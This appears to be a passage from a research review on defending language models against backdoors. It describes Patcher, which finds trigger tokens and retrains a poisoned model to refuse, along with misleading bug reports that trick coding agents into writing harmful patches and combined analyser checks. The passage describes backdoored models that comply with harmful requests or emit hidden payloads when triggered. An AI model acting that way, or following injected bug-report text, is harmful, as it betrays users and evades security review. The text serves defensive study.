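If a user has already received a payload, the model's owner may be able to remove the backdoor. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that starts from one reported request and its harmful response. The owner also needs the model's weights and a few hundred clean examples, but not the poisoned data or the trigger.

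Patcher first looks for the trigger in the reported request. For each token, it calculates how strongly a small change in the token's internal representation would affect the probability of the harmful response. It then sorts the tokens into high- and low-sensitivity groups and treats the high-sensitivity group as the trigger. In tests on chat models, this found 90% to 98% of the true trigger tokens, and 81% to 91% of the tokens it picked belonged to the trigger.

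In the second stage, Patcher further trains the model to refuse other harmful requests, both with the suspected trigger inserted and without it. A penalty discourages changes to the model's existing behaviour on harmless requests and on harmful ones without the trigger. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's new next-token probabilities are from its old ones.

The penalty preserves the model's performance on ordinary inputs. When Gao and colleagues left it out on a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the attack almost never succeeded, but accuracy fell from about 93% to 49%, no better than chance.

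Most of the experiments concern chat models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. The researchers also tested a code model with about eight billion parameters, where the backdoor produces fixed harmful code. For two of the five attacks, the share of triggered outputs that contained the payload fell from 96% to 1%, while pass@1 on HumanEval went from 62% to 61%, a drop too small to mean much. They report near-zero attack success for the other attacks. As in most such studies, the attack rate includes payloads whether or not the program around them works.

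Patcher's main weakness is that it depends on a report. Users have no reason to report a payload when the code works, so someone has to find it by another method first. The amount of clean data matters less. With 50 clean examples instead of 300, the attack still succeeded 7% to 10% of the time.

### Misleading bug reports and combined checks

Scanning or repairing a model doesn't protect against a misleading bug report, because the model isn't poisoned. Reducing the request to its functional requirements would probably not help either, since the misleading text looks like part of the bug description. Chen and colleagues tried two widely used defences against SWExploit and found both insufficient.

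The project therefore has to check the patch itself. Static analysis takes little compute, but Bandit missed most of the successful attacks by Trad and colleagues. Running more checks on every patch should catch more attacks. Tessa and colleagues recommend combining several analysers with a model and executable tests, and rejecting code that fails any of them.

That rule catches more payloads but also rejects more good code. Suppose a project uses three checks, each of which misses half of all payloads and wrongly rejects 10% of good patches. If their errors are independent, one payload in eight gets past all three (0.5³ = 12.5%), but 27% of good patches fail at least one (1 − 0.9³). The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Two analysers that match similar patterns will miss many of the same payloads, so adding the second helps less than the calculation suggests. A security test or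 a coverage report complements an analyser better because it fails for different reasons.

The project also has to decide what happens to a rejected patch. If a person reviews each one, a project that receives ten good patches a day would have to re-examine about three of them. If the software discards them, the agent's work on those bugs is lost. Sending a patch back to the agent until every check passes takes less human effort than reviewing it, but it repeats PromSec's loop, which produced code that passed the analyser and often didn't run. The functional tests therefore have to run again after every security fix.
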